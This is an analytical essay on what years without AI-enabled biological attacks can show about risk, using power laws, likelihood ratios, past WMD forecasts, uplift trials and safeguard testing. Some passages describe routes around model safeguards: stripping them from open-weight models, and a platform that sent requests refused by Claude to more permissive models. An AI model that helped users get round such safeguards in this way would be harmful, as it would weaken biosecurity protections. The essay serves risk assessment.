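Large events are too rare for us to learn much about them in a few years, so it's natural to look at smaller ones. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* explains why this would work if event sizes followed a power law. The same mathematical function would describe the frequency of both small and catastrophic events, so we could use how often the small ones happen to calculate how often to expect the large ones.

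Suppose a single power law with Clauset's exponent linked biological events of every size. Going from 100,000 deaths down to ten makes events 10,000^0.53, or about 132, times as common. The elevated rate of 1.5% a year for epidemics above 100,000 deaths would then imply about two events a year that kill more than ten people. The baseline of 0.3% would imply about 0.4 a year. The likelihood ratio for eighteen months without any such event is

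exp((1.98 − 0.40) × 1.5) ≈ 11

in favour of the baseline. When we counted only the large epidemics, the same eighteen months gave 1.018.

If the four explanations started at 25% each, the probability that too little time has passed would fall to about 3%. But "threshold too low" and "latent danger" would each rise to 34%. Even this much stronger evidence can't distinguish between them, because both predict the baseline rate for now.

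There are good reasons to distrust the 11 to 1 ratio, even though it seems to solve the problem of rare events. Clauset's power law holds only for wars with at least 7,061 deaths, and we have extended it down to ten. If we count only events with at least 7,061 deaths, the elevated rate implies one about every sixteen years, and eighteen quiet months favour the baseline by only 1.08 to 1. Nearly all of the apparent evidence comes from the absence of smaller events, and the law failed at those sizes even for wars.

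The history of bioterrorism also counts against it. At 0.4 events a year, we would expect about sixteen biological events with more than ten deaths in the past forty years. The only fatal attack on Olvera's list, the anthrax letters, killed five people. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts' 0.3% also includes accidents and attacks by governments, but the gap is large. Either the experts' baseline is much too high, or small and large biological events don't follow this law. If they don't, the lack of small events since April 2025 can't be strong evidence against the elevated rate.

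The ratio is also very sensitive to the exponent. Lowering the exponent from 1.53 to 1.46, which is within Clauset's margin of error, would make the ratio 3.5 to 1. Raising it to 1.60 would make the ratio 92 to 1.

### An outbreak either spreads or dies out

For epidemics in particular, small events are a poor guide to large ones, because a virus that spreads between people can kill almost nobody or millions, depending on how many others each infected person infects. A bomb kills people near it, so a slightly bigger bomb kills slightly more.

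If each person infects 0.5 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person reaches an average of two people in total. If each infects 0.9, it reaches ten. If each person infects more than one other on average, the outbreak can grow until people become immune or change their behaviour, but it can still die out early by chance. In the simplest model, if each person infects 1.5 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one person dies out 42% of the time. But if ten people are infected at the same moment, the chance that all ten chains of infection die out is 0.42 to the tenth power, or about one in 6,000.

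Outbreaks therefore tend to be either very small or very large. Some fall in between, because health authorities can bring the average number of people each case infects below one partway through. The SARS outbreak of 2003, for example, ended after about 800 deaths. Still, we shouldn't expect every epidemic that kills 100,000 people to come with dozens of mid-sized ones.

Righetti's model is based on this split. He thinks one attack in five becomes an epidemic, so there would be only four failed attacks for each epidemic. Clauset's exponent would give 131 events with between ten and 100,000 deaths for each one with more than 100,000.

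Righetti expects 0.057 attacks a year with AI and 0.008 without, counting both successes and failures. Eighteen months without any attack favour the lower rate by 1.08 to 1, compared with 1.01 to 1 if we count only epidemics. Counting failures makes the evidence about five times as strong, but still weak. This assumes that somebody would notice a failed attack that made only a few people ill.

### What the terrorism record implies

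Terrorist attacks are a more natural model for biological terrorism than wars are, and the record of them is much larger. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) analyzed 13,274 attacks between 1968 and 2007 that killed at least one person. The death tolls of attacks that killed ten or more people fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.4.

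Clauset and Woodard (2013) tested whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a freak event. The attack on New York killed 2,749 people by their count, while the next largest attack in the data killed about 500. They removed New York from the data, fitted power laws to many random resamples of the remaining attacks, and calculated about a 30% chance of at least one attack that large over the forty years the data cover. Two other heavy-tailed distributions fitted the data about as well and gave 19% and 11%. Using only attacks from before 2001 gave a similar answer, so someone using these methods in 2000 could have seen that an attack several times larger than any on record was quite possible.

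This is the best case for learning about large events from small ones. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, suggested that "accurate estimates of the probability of large events" might come from modelling the frequency of much less severe ones. The record gives this some support. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, but the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%.

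If we apply the terrorism exponent to epidemics, however, we get nonsense.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | Events above 10 deaths for each one above 100,000 | Events above 10 deaths a year if the large rate is 1.5% | The same if the large rate is 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.53 | Wars between states | 132 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1.93 | International terrorist attacks | 5,200 | 79 | 16 |
| 2.4 | All terrorist attacks | 400,000 | 6,000 | 1,200 |

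With an exponent of 2.4, even the baseline rate would mean 1,200 biological events a year with more than ten deaths. Nothing like that has ever happened, so the quiet would rule out both rates instead of helping us choose between them. The same exponent is very reassuring if we start from the rate of small attacks and estimate the rate of large ones. If one biological attack a year killed more than ten people, we would expect one that killed more than 100,000 about once in 400,000 years. With the exponent for wars, we would expect one every 132 years.

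Those two answers differ by a factor of 3,000, and we have no good way to choose between them. Clauset and Woodard found that attacks with unconventional weapons have a heavier tail than attacks with guns, knives or explosives, so an exponent of 2.4 is probably too high for biological attacks. But they note that chemical and biological attacks of every size have been rare, so there are very few to estimate an exponent from. Even for ordinary terrorism, extrapolating from about 500 deaths to 2,749 gave chances from 11% to 30%, depending on which of their three distributions they used. Extrapolating from ten deaths to 100,000 goes much further beyond the data.

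Cyberattacks suit this method better because they are numerous and their costs vary widely. An analyst could estimate an exponent from the attacks themselves instead of borrowing one from wars, but would still have to check that attacks costing $10 billion come from the same process as those costing $10,000. That is doubtful if criminals carry out most of the small attacks and governments carry out most of the large ones.

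AI could also change the exponent. Suppose biological events with more than ten deaths stay at 0.4 a year, but AI helps attackers turn more of them into catastrophes. If the exponent falls from 1.53 to 1.36, the rate of events above 100,000 deaths rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. The absence of small events would then be equally likely with or without the added danger, giving a likelihood ratio of 1. To learn anything from small events, we have to assume that AI makes attacks more common without making them worse, but people who worry about AI and biology fear that it will do both.

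## Working out how long the quiet must last

Since small attacks are a poor guide to large ones, the main evidence in the record is the number of years without a large one. The earlier calculations showed how far a given number of quiet years should change our beliefs. Someone deciding when to relax a threshold has the reverse problem. They know how strong they want the evidence to be and need to work out how many quiet years would provide it.

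### The formula

Call the yearly probability of an event p0 if the capability adds no danger and p1 if it does. The chance of T quiet years is then (1 − p0)ᵀ if the capability is harmless and (1 − p1)ᵀ if it is dangerous. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio in favour of "harmless". For that ratio to reach some value K, we need

[(1 − p0) / (1 − p1)]ᵀ = K

and taking logarithms of both sides gives

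T = ln K / ln[(1 − p0) / (1 − p1)]

For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, p0 is 0.3% and p1 is 1.5%. Each quiet year multiplies the odds in favor of p0 by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.0122. The natural logarithm of 1.0122 is about 0.0121 and that of 10 is 2.303, so multiplying the odds by 10 takes 2.303/0.0121, or about 190, quiet years.

When both probabilities are small, the number of quiet years needed is roughly ln K divided by the difference between the two probabilities. ln K is about 1.1 for a ratio of 3, 2.3 for a ratio of 10 and 3 for a ratio of 20. If p0 is zero and K is 20, this is the rule of three again. The waiting time grows slowly with K because each quiet year multiplies the ratio, so a ratio of 100 takes only twice as long to reach as a ratio of 10.

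How large a ratio to ask for depends on where people start.

| Belief at the start that the capability is harmless | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 10 | After a ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 91% | 95% |
| 25% | 50% | 77% | 87% |
| 10% | 25% | 53% | 69% |

With a ratio of 3, an undecided person would lean towards "harmless" but could easily be wrong. A ratio of 10 would bring someone who strongly suspected danger to about even odds, so it is roughly the lowest ratio that could settle an argument. Even with a ratio of 20, that person would still see a 31% chance that the capability is dangerous.

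The next table gives the waiting times in years. The last row uses average rates instead of yearly probabilities.

| Harmless against dangerous, per year | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% against 0.4% (the panel's baseline and its estimate with safeguards) | 1,100 | 2,300 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% against 0.6% (the medians of Righetti's reviewers) | 219 | 459 | 597 |
| 0.15% against 1.05% (Righetti's central estimates) | 121 | 254 | 331 |
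| 0.3% against 1.5% (the panel's baseline and elevated rate) | 91 | 190 | 247 |
| 0.15% against 12.75% (Righetti's baseline and the top of his interval with AI) | 8 | 17 | 22 |
| One event a decade against one a year | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

For every central estimate of the biological danger, reaching even the weakest of these ratios would take about a lifetime of quiet or more. Clauset estimated a similar 100 to 140 years for the long peace, although he used a significance test. If investigators miss half of all attacks, the waiting times double. But if a dangerous capability would cause a harm about once a year, as it might with some kinds of cyberattack, three quiet years would be good evidence against the danger.

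### The quiet may end first

Reaching a ratio of 10 takes 190 quiet years, and the quiet may not last that long. Even if AI adds no risk, the panel's baseline rate of 0.3% a year implies a 43% chance of a large human-caused epidemic in that time. If investigators couldn't tell whether AI was involved, that epidemic would multiply the odds of danger by five, since 1.5% is five times 0.3%. This would offset the evidence from about 133 quiet years.

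A government could also make the opposite mistake, declaring a dangerous capability harmless after 190 quiet years. If the capability is dangerous and the rate is 1.5%, the chance of that many quiet years is 6%, so the government would make this mistake in about 6% of the cases where the danger was real.

### A forecast from 2005

We can try the formula on old forecasts whose deadlines have passed. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reported the views of 85 security experts on weapons of mass destruction. Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 people whose opinions he respected and warned that the result was not a scientific poll.

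In his survey, Lugar asked about the risks of nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks separately, so no respondent gave a combined estimate. He wrote that the combined risk of such an attack somewhere in the world was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten.

| Attack | Median, five years | Average, five years | Median, ten years | Average, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
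| Nuclear explosion | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Dirty bomb affecting much of a city | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Lugar pointed out that these risks aren't independent, so one can't combine them by multiplying. But multiplying the medians as though they were independent gives 48% and 67%, close to what he reported. If the same few terrorist groups were behind all four risks, the combined five-year figure could be much lower, as low as the 25% for a dirty bomb alone.

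Suppose we take the 50% at face value and compare it with a sceptic's 5%. After five quiet years, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, in the sceptic's favour. After twenty, it is 1.9 to the fourth power, or about 13. This assumes that the experts and the sceptic would repeat their estimates for each later five-year period, although the survey looked no further than ten years ahead for attacks. If we use Lugar's own 70% for the first decade, ten quiet years favour the sceptic by 3 to 1.

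A 50% forecast of an attack within five years leaves an even chance that nothing happens, and the risk isn't concentrated in the final year. At a constant rate, the chance of an attack in 2010 was about 13%, the same as in each of the years before. Such forecasts are easy to misread, and after four quiet years a post on Arms Control Wonk (2009) suggested that 2010 would have to be a very bad year for the five-year estimates to be valid.

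### Was it really quiet?

According to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024), none of the attacks Lugar asked about had happened since 2005. This is right under his wording, but two cases come close. In August 2013, sarin gas killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, but the United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government, and Lugar's chemical question covered only terrorists. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, though the explosions seem to have caused most of the deaths. Lugar asked about "major" attacks with "numerous fatalities" and didn't say how many that meant.

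The word "terrorist" matters a lot here because it excludes Ghouta. The experts' 50% implies about 0.14 attacks a year and the sceptic's 5% about 0.01, so a single attack would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by more than thirteen. Counting Ghouta would cancel the sceptic's 13 to 1 advantage and leave the two sides about even.

Later writers changed the wording when they cited the survey. In an appendix to the same report, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) list publications that cited it. Charles Digges's article for the Bellona Foundation had a headline about a 70% chance of a *nuclear* terrorist act, but the 70% covered all four kinds of attack. Edieal Pinker's paper on terror warnings described the ten-year averages as probabilities of an attack on the United States, but Lugar had asked about the whole world. Checking these versions against the record would not test the experts'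 actual forecasts.

### Which of the experts were wrong

*Wall Street Journal* columnist Carl Bialik argued in 2005 that arms experts tend to overstate risk because it makes their expertise more valuable. The median respondent to Lugar's survey that year put the chance of a major biological attack within ten years at 20%, so most respondents thought it probably wouldn't happen. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) still includes the survey among the notorious prophecies of a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years, which is unfair to most of the people who answered it.

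Suppose the sceptic puts that chance at 1%. Ten quiet years then favour the sceptic over the median respondent, who put it at 20%, by only 0.99/0.80, or 1.24 to 1. Four respondents put the chance at 97% or more, and the same ten years favour the sceptic over them by at least 33 to 1. The quiet supports Bialik's complaint about those four, but it is very weak evidence on whether everyone else exaggerated.

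### Four views of nuclear terrorism

Forecasts of nuclear terrorism differed even more. In 2007, according to Econlib (2011), the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city within ten years at 87%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected to a similar forecast of 20% a year, which would make an attack within twenty years almost certain, and suggested a probability ten times lower.

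Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumed two capable terrorist groups, each with a 30% chance a year of trying to get a bomb or the material for one. He gave each attempt about a 20% chance of getting something usable, then a 40% chance of turning it into a working weapon and a 70% chance of delivering it. Each attempt therefore had a 5.6% chance of ending in an explosion, and 0.6 attempts a year gave a yearly risk of 3.4%, or 29% over a decade. Bunn offered these only as one plausible set of numbers. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of building the weapon would cut the yearly risk to 0.8%.

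The political scientist John Mueller argued the opposite in *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He listed twenty obstacles between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. If the group had a 50% chance of getting past each one, its chance of getting past all twenty would be less than one in a million. If it had a one-in-three chance at each, its overall chance would be less than one in three billion.

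Mueller says he chose 50% to favour the terrorists, but multiplying the chances assumes that the obstacles are independent. A group skilled enough to get past the first ten is probably better than average at the rest. If one group in a hundred had a 90% chance at each obstacle, the average chance of success across all groups would be about one in 800, over a thousand times Mueller's higher figure.

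Graham Allison of Harvard, also one of Lugar's respondents, wrote in 2004 that a nuclear terrorist attack in the coming decade was more likely than not. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that it would happen by the end of 2014, and lost.

No nuclear attack has happened since any of these forecasts. The table extends each forecast at a constant rate to 2026.

| Forecaster | Implied yearly probability | Chance of the quiet so far | Quiet years for a ratio of 10 in favour of almost no risk |
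|---|---|---|---|
| Garwin, 2007 | 18% | 2% | 11 |
| Allison, 2004 | 7% | 21% | 32 |
| Bunn, 2006 | 3.4% | 50% | 67 |

The quiet since 2007 favours Bunn's estimate over Garwin's by about 25 to 1, but the quiet since 2006 favours Mueller's over Bunn's by only 2 to 1. The quiet has therefore more or less disproved Garwin's forecast, the boldest of the three, but the serious dispute between Bunn and Mueller remains open. It is even less useful for distinguishing between Mueller's own two figures, one in a million and one in three billion. At 0.6 attempts a year, it would take about four million quiet years to favour the lower figure by 10 to 1.

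Allison defended his forecast in PRISM's *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2018). He compared the lost bet to a coin that is slightly more likely to land heads but lands tails once, and said that refuting him would take "a lifetime of successive decades" without an attack. He also forecast a 51% or higher chance of an attack by the end of 2024, and none occurred. If he puts the chance at 51% a decade and a sceptic puts it at 1%, two quiet decades favour the sceptic by about 4 to 1. The ratio would reach 10 to 1 after 33 quiet years and 20 to 1 after 43. Allison is therefore right that one decade proved little, but strong evidence against his forecast would take less than a lifetime to accumulate.

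He has another defence, which no number of quiet years could refute. His 2004 forecast was for a world without significant new preventive measures, and governments then took many. He says we may have been lucky, or those measures may have lowered the risk. Righetti's 1.05% also applies only if no further safeguards are added.

### Time to prepare

The formula treats an attack as possible from the first day, but someone who gets access to a dangerous model can't start an epidemic the next day. Michael Montague, one of the experts Olvera consulted, assumed that an attacker would have to run a project for several hundred days without anyone noticing.

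Suppose every such project takes ten months. Then no attack that depends on the capability can happen in the first ten months after it appears, however dangerous it is, so quiet in those months has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. Adding ten months to a wait of 190 years makes little difference, but it matters a great deal for the eighteen-month record we have since April 2025. Only the last eight months would count, and the ratio in favour of the panel's baseline would fall from 1.018 to 1.008.

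Real projects vary in length, and people who start them often give up. Righetti collected several estimates of how long would-be attackers keep going.

| Source | Still trying after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case studies of past plots | 46–58% | 37–64% | 5–45% | 5–25% |
| Surveyed experts and superforecasters | 35% | 15% | 5% | 1% |
| Righetti's own estimate | 32% | 16% | 8% | 4% |

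The case studies include bomb plots as well as biological crimes, and Rose Hadshar, who compiled them, had to estimate from public reports how long each one took. Righetti compared the results with how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. In his own estimate, which starts with people who have already put in a month, half of those remaining drop out each time the length of the effort doubles. He is very unsure of this estimate, and his range for the share still going at twelve months is 2% to 30%.

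Judging by these figures, nearly everyone would probably give up on a long project, though the figures don't measure how long a successful one takes. If the work takes a year, about 8% of those who put in the first month will still be working on it at the end. If AI cut the work to three months, 32% would be, so four times as many people might finish. We could also start drawing conclusions from the quiet nine months sooner. If AI instead encouraged people to persist with a project that still took a year, more of them would succeed, but we would have to wait just as long to learn anything from the quiet.

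When some attacks take longer to prepare than others, the quiet starts to count as evidence gradually. If half of the attacks we fear would take six months to prepare and half would take eighteen, then eighteen months after the capability appears, the quick ones have had a year in which to happen and the slow ones have had no time at all. The quiet would then count as six months of evidence, the average of the two.

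### Rates that rise or fall

A constant rate also poorly describes the danger many people fear, which would grow as models improve and spread. Suppose the elevated rate starts at 1.5% a year and doubles every year, while the baseline stays at 0.3%.

| Quiet years | Elevated rate by then, in epidemics a year | Likelihood ratio in favour of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.15 |
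| 5 | 0.48 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 1.92 | 15 |

The ratio reaches 10 after a little less than seven years, compared with 190 years at a constant rate. Nearly all of that evidence comes in the last two years. Someone who expects the danger to double every year has no reason to change their mind after three quiet years, but should have largely given up that expectation after seven.

The wait is short because the forecast rate keeps doubling, and by the seventh year it implies more than one large epidemic a year, which hardly anyone predicts. If the doubling stops after three years, with the rate at 12%, reaching a ratio of 10 takes about 21 years. If it stops after two, at 6%, it takes about 41. The length of the wait depends mostly on where the rise ends, so people who expect a rising danger should say where they think it will end.

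The danger could also fall, for example if vaccines and DNA screening improve. Suppose the capability adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk at first, and better defences halve that addition every ten years. Over all future years, the added risk then totals about 0.17 expected epidemics. Even if the quiet lasted forever, the likelihood ratio would never go above 1.19, so the quiet could never show whether the capability had been dangerous.

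### Old models and new ones

Quiet years with weaker AI models don't show that more capable models are safe, just as years of cars crossing a bridge safely don't show that it can hold a lorry. Quiet years with more capable models are evidence about weaker ones, since a bridge that carries heavy lorries every day will also carry cars.

A newer model can usually do whatever an older one could, and more. If people can use it just as freely, it must add at least as much danger as the older model did. Quiet years with the newer model are therefore evidence that neither model is very dangerous, but quiet years with the older model are evidence only about that model, since the newer one may make an attack feasible that wasn't before.

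The number of quiet months that count as evidence therefore depends on the capability threshold. Suppose the claim is that the ability OpenAI's o3 showed in April 2025 raises the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. All eighteen months count against it, and the ratio is 1.018. If the same claim is made about the level that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to have reached in September 2026, only one month counts, and the ratio is 1.001. Someone arguing that the o3 level was too low a threshold can use the quiet since Mythos 5.1 appeared, though it is weak evidence. But the quiet from 2025 can't be used to argue that the Mythos 5.1 level is also too low.

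The argument from newer models to older ones holds only if people can use the newer models just as freely. A quiet month with a restricted model such as Claude Fable 5 may be weaker evidence about the o3 level than a quiet month with o3 itself. The older threshold depends on whether people could still get as much help as o3 gave from some model, including one they could download.

The formula also shows how much anyone could learn about a model before a better one replaces it. For T quiet years to give a ratio of K, the rates must differ by about ln K divided by T. If developers release a more capable model every six months, a ratio of 10 within that time requires a difference of 2.3/0.5, or about 4.6 events a year. Some cyber incidents may be that frequent, but large epidemics are not, so in biology no model will stay the most capable for long enough to build up a useful safety record of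 its own.

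## Finding evidence that separates the explanations faster

A quiet year is likely under all four explanations, so we learn faster from observations that are likely under one and unlikely under the others. The explanations imply different results for several checks that researchers could do in weeks or months.

If the threshold was too low, people who use the capability with safeguards off should do little better than people without it. If safeguards worked, people should do much better with them off and lose most of that advantage with them on. If the danger is latent, attempts should be getting further than they used to but still failing for lack of the same thing. If too little time has passed, somebody should already be preparing an attack.

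### Does the capability help?

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with AI than with other tools. The largest one in a biology laboratory ran from June to August 2025, and is the trial with novices that the forecasters tried to predict. The non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and asked them to complete tasks that model part of the work of making a virus, using a harmless virus. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so safeguards on the models can't explain the result.

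The 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group who completed the three core tasks were only four and five people, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. To see how much this tells us, suppose each person in the AI group had a chance p of completing them. The probability of exactly four completions among 77 people is proportional to p⁴(1 − p)⁷³. If we treat the internet group's 6.6% as the exact rate without AI, then p is 6.6% if AI made no difference and 13.2% if it doubled success. The likelihood ratio in favour of no difference is

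(0.066 / 0.132)⁴ × (0.934 / 0.868)⁷³ ≈ 13

A century of quiet gives a ratio of only 3.3 to 1 at the expert panel's rates. But five completions are too few to estimate the internet group's rate precisely. "No difference" fits both groups best if everybody had a 5.9% chance of completing, and "doubled" fits best if the chances were 3.9% without AI and 7.8% with it. If we compare the two claims at these best-fitting rates, the ratio from the two groups' results falls to 2.6 to 1.

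| Supposed effect of AI | Ratio in favour of no effect, internet rate exact | Ratio in favour of no effect, internet rate uncertain | Quiet years to match the second ratio (0.3% against 1.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies success by 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 27 |
| Doubles success | 13 | 2.6 | 78 |
| Adds ten percentage points | 96 | 38 | 300 |

The trial is strong evidence against the gain of ten percentage points that Righetti assumes in his elevated rate, although his test, unlike the trial, would have people make a whole virus. The trial can barely distinguish a little help from none. Active Site's researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, they would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. They had planned for 19% of the internet group to succeed, but the tasks were much harder than they expected.

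Counting only full completions also leaves out partial progress. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still makes a modest benefit more likely than no benefit.

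Suppose the four explanations start at 25% each, and the three that treat the danger as real all imply that AI doubles novices' success. The cautious ratio of 2.6 then raises "threshold too low" to 46%, while eighteen quiet months raised it to 25.1%. But AI might be dangerous mainly because it helps people who already have some training. If there is a 50% chance that the danger has nothing to do with novices, the trial raises "threshold too low" only to 32%.

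The trial's conditions could have biased its results in either direction. Ho and Berg had warned that such trials overestimate the danger if they supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and underestimate it if they are shorter than a real attempt or the participants are less determined. Active Site supplied the equipment and allowed eight weeks. The participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But those who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

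### What the forecasters made of it

After the trial, the median estimate of outbreak risk among the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This drop was small, but decades of quiet would have changed their estimates less. Someone whose belief follows a gamma distribution with a mean of 0.3% and a shape of 0.5 would need to see 83 quiet years before the mean fell to 0.2%.

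The trial may not explain all of the change in the forecasts, because the forecasters also saw one another's estimates before answering again. The fifteen who had predicted the trial best were less worried to begin with, and their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters' median estimate would only about double. This seems reasonable, since an attacker also needs a motive, materials and a way to avoid being caught. So even a perfect trial would leave much of the disagreement about risk unresolved.

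### Newer models and better-trained users

The models in Active Site's trial are now more than a year old, so it matters why the participants failed. If they lacked hands-on skill, better advice wouldn't have helped much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a review of the participants' conversations, which found that the models had often given wrong advice and that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Inexperience was therefore not the only barrier, and the 2025 result could be a poor guide to what novices can do now.

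In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, some of the same researchers (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) go further, arguing that nobody should rely on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial partly supports this view. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the organisers had expected to be difficult, but over 90% of participants failed to complete the core tasks.

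AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than the experts' 22% but only about half of what the latest models scored alone. So novices seem to get only part of the help a model could give, and they might get more with practice. But novices did no better with AI on a long-form virology test.

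The evidence about trained users is thinner. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. It also describes the laboratory evidence for novices as mixed. Anthropic found that its models helped people with PhDs work faster and write better experimental plans than with the internet alone, but Hindustan Times reports that every plan still contained an error that would have made it fail.

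Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later in 2026. The median forecaster predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat that year. Suppose instead that 16 of 77 people succeeded with AI and five of 76 without. Even allowing for uncertainty about the success rate with the internet alone, that result would favour a gain of fifteen percentage points over no gain by about 30 to 1, which is evidence that quiet years could not give us.

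Trials are slow by industry standards, though. One of the organisers wrote in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether cheaper tests are still reliable. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, which is little for a large developer, and he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. He adds that this schedule makes sense only when a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model.

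A trial also can't include making a weapon. Making parts of one to show that AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, as Hindustan Times points out. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes and then judge how much harder it would be to make a real weapon.

### Do the safeguards hold?

Silence can't settle this question soon either. The expert panel put the yearly risk at 0.4% with strong safeguards and 1.25% without them. The number of quiet years needed for a likelihood ratio of 10 between those rates is

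ln 10 / ln(0.996 / 0.9875) ≈ 270

Testers can learn more in a few days by trying to get past the safeguards themselves. Suppose that good safeguards let through one determined attempt in 100 and poor ones let through one in four. If ten skilled people each make an attempt and all fail, the likelihood ratio in favour of good safeguards is (0.99/0.75)¹⁰, or about 16. The attempts have to be independent, since ten people trying the same trick provide little more evidence than one. Testers also need to repeat the exercise when the model changes or attackers find new methods.

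Counting refusals is easier, but a refusal rate doesn't show how much useful information remains in the answers that get through. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) makes this point in a test of six configurations of AI assistants for biology. Two configurations met the study's standard for intervening selectively, but in both, the effect came from the underlying Claude Opus model, not the extra filters around it. On new questions, the safeguards still intervened selectively, but they interfered with more than 20% of the harmless ones, exceeding the study's limit. Mahato concludes that the results don't demonstrate any reduction in biological risk.

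More outside testing may be coming. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the government is providing £100 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. So up to two thirds of the money would come from companies whose safeguards the lab may have to judge.

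The most useful experiment would combine an uplift trial with a test of safeguards. One group would use the internet, another a model without safeguards, and a third the same model with safeguards. If the second group did well and the third did no better than the first, that would be good evidence that the safeguards work. If all three did equally badly, the safeguards would have no danger to prevent, at least from people like the participants. Active Site's trial had only the first two groups.

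### The models anyone can download

We can get some of the same information by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and remove the safeguards from. The closer open-weight models are to closed models in ability, the less the closed models' safeguards can explain the quiet years.

If open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months, attackers have had an unprotected alternative for about fourteen of the eighteen months since OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists. If the yearly risk was 0.4% in the first four months and 1.25% afterwards, it averaged about 1.06% over the eighteen months. Safeguards on closed models would then have removed only about a fifth as much risk as they could have if there were no open-weight models.

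This assumes that attackers readily switch from one model to another, and some blocked users do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform for life scientists whose developer used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. But an open-weight model that matches a closed one on a benchmark may still be worse at a long practical project, and running it without outside help takes some skill. The lag in usefulness could therefore be longer than four months.

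Trials with open-weight models would provide far better evidence than fourteen quiet months do, but so far they have produced little. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developer Reflection tested whether Beam helped novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did. It concluded that neither model gave material help. But the trial was small, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Comparing the two models with each other also can't show that neither helps more than the internet.

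The panel also assumed a law requiring DNA screening when it gave the 0.4% figure. In February 2026, Transformer reported that the United States had no such requirement in force. President Trump had rescinded an earlier order, and two senators had just introduced a bill. So such a law can't explain why the United States had been quiet until then.

### Attempts and near misses

Nuclear engineers also have to judge the risk of disasters that rarely happen, so they study near misses. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The reactor was running at low power and the operators worked out the problem in about twenty minutes, so the core was unharmed. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there misread the signs, and part of the core melted.

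The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews incidents at power plants to find precursors, which are events that complete part of the path to an accident. Analysts estimate how likely each incident was to end in core damage, given what had already gone wrong. They count it as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

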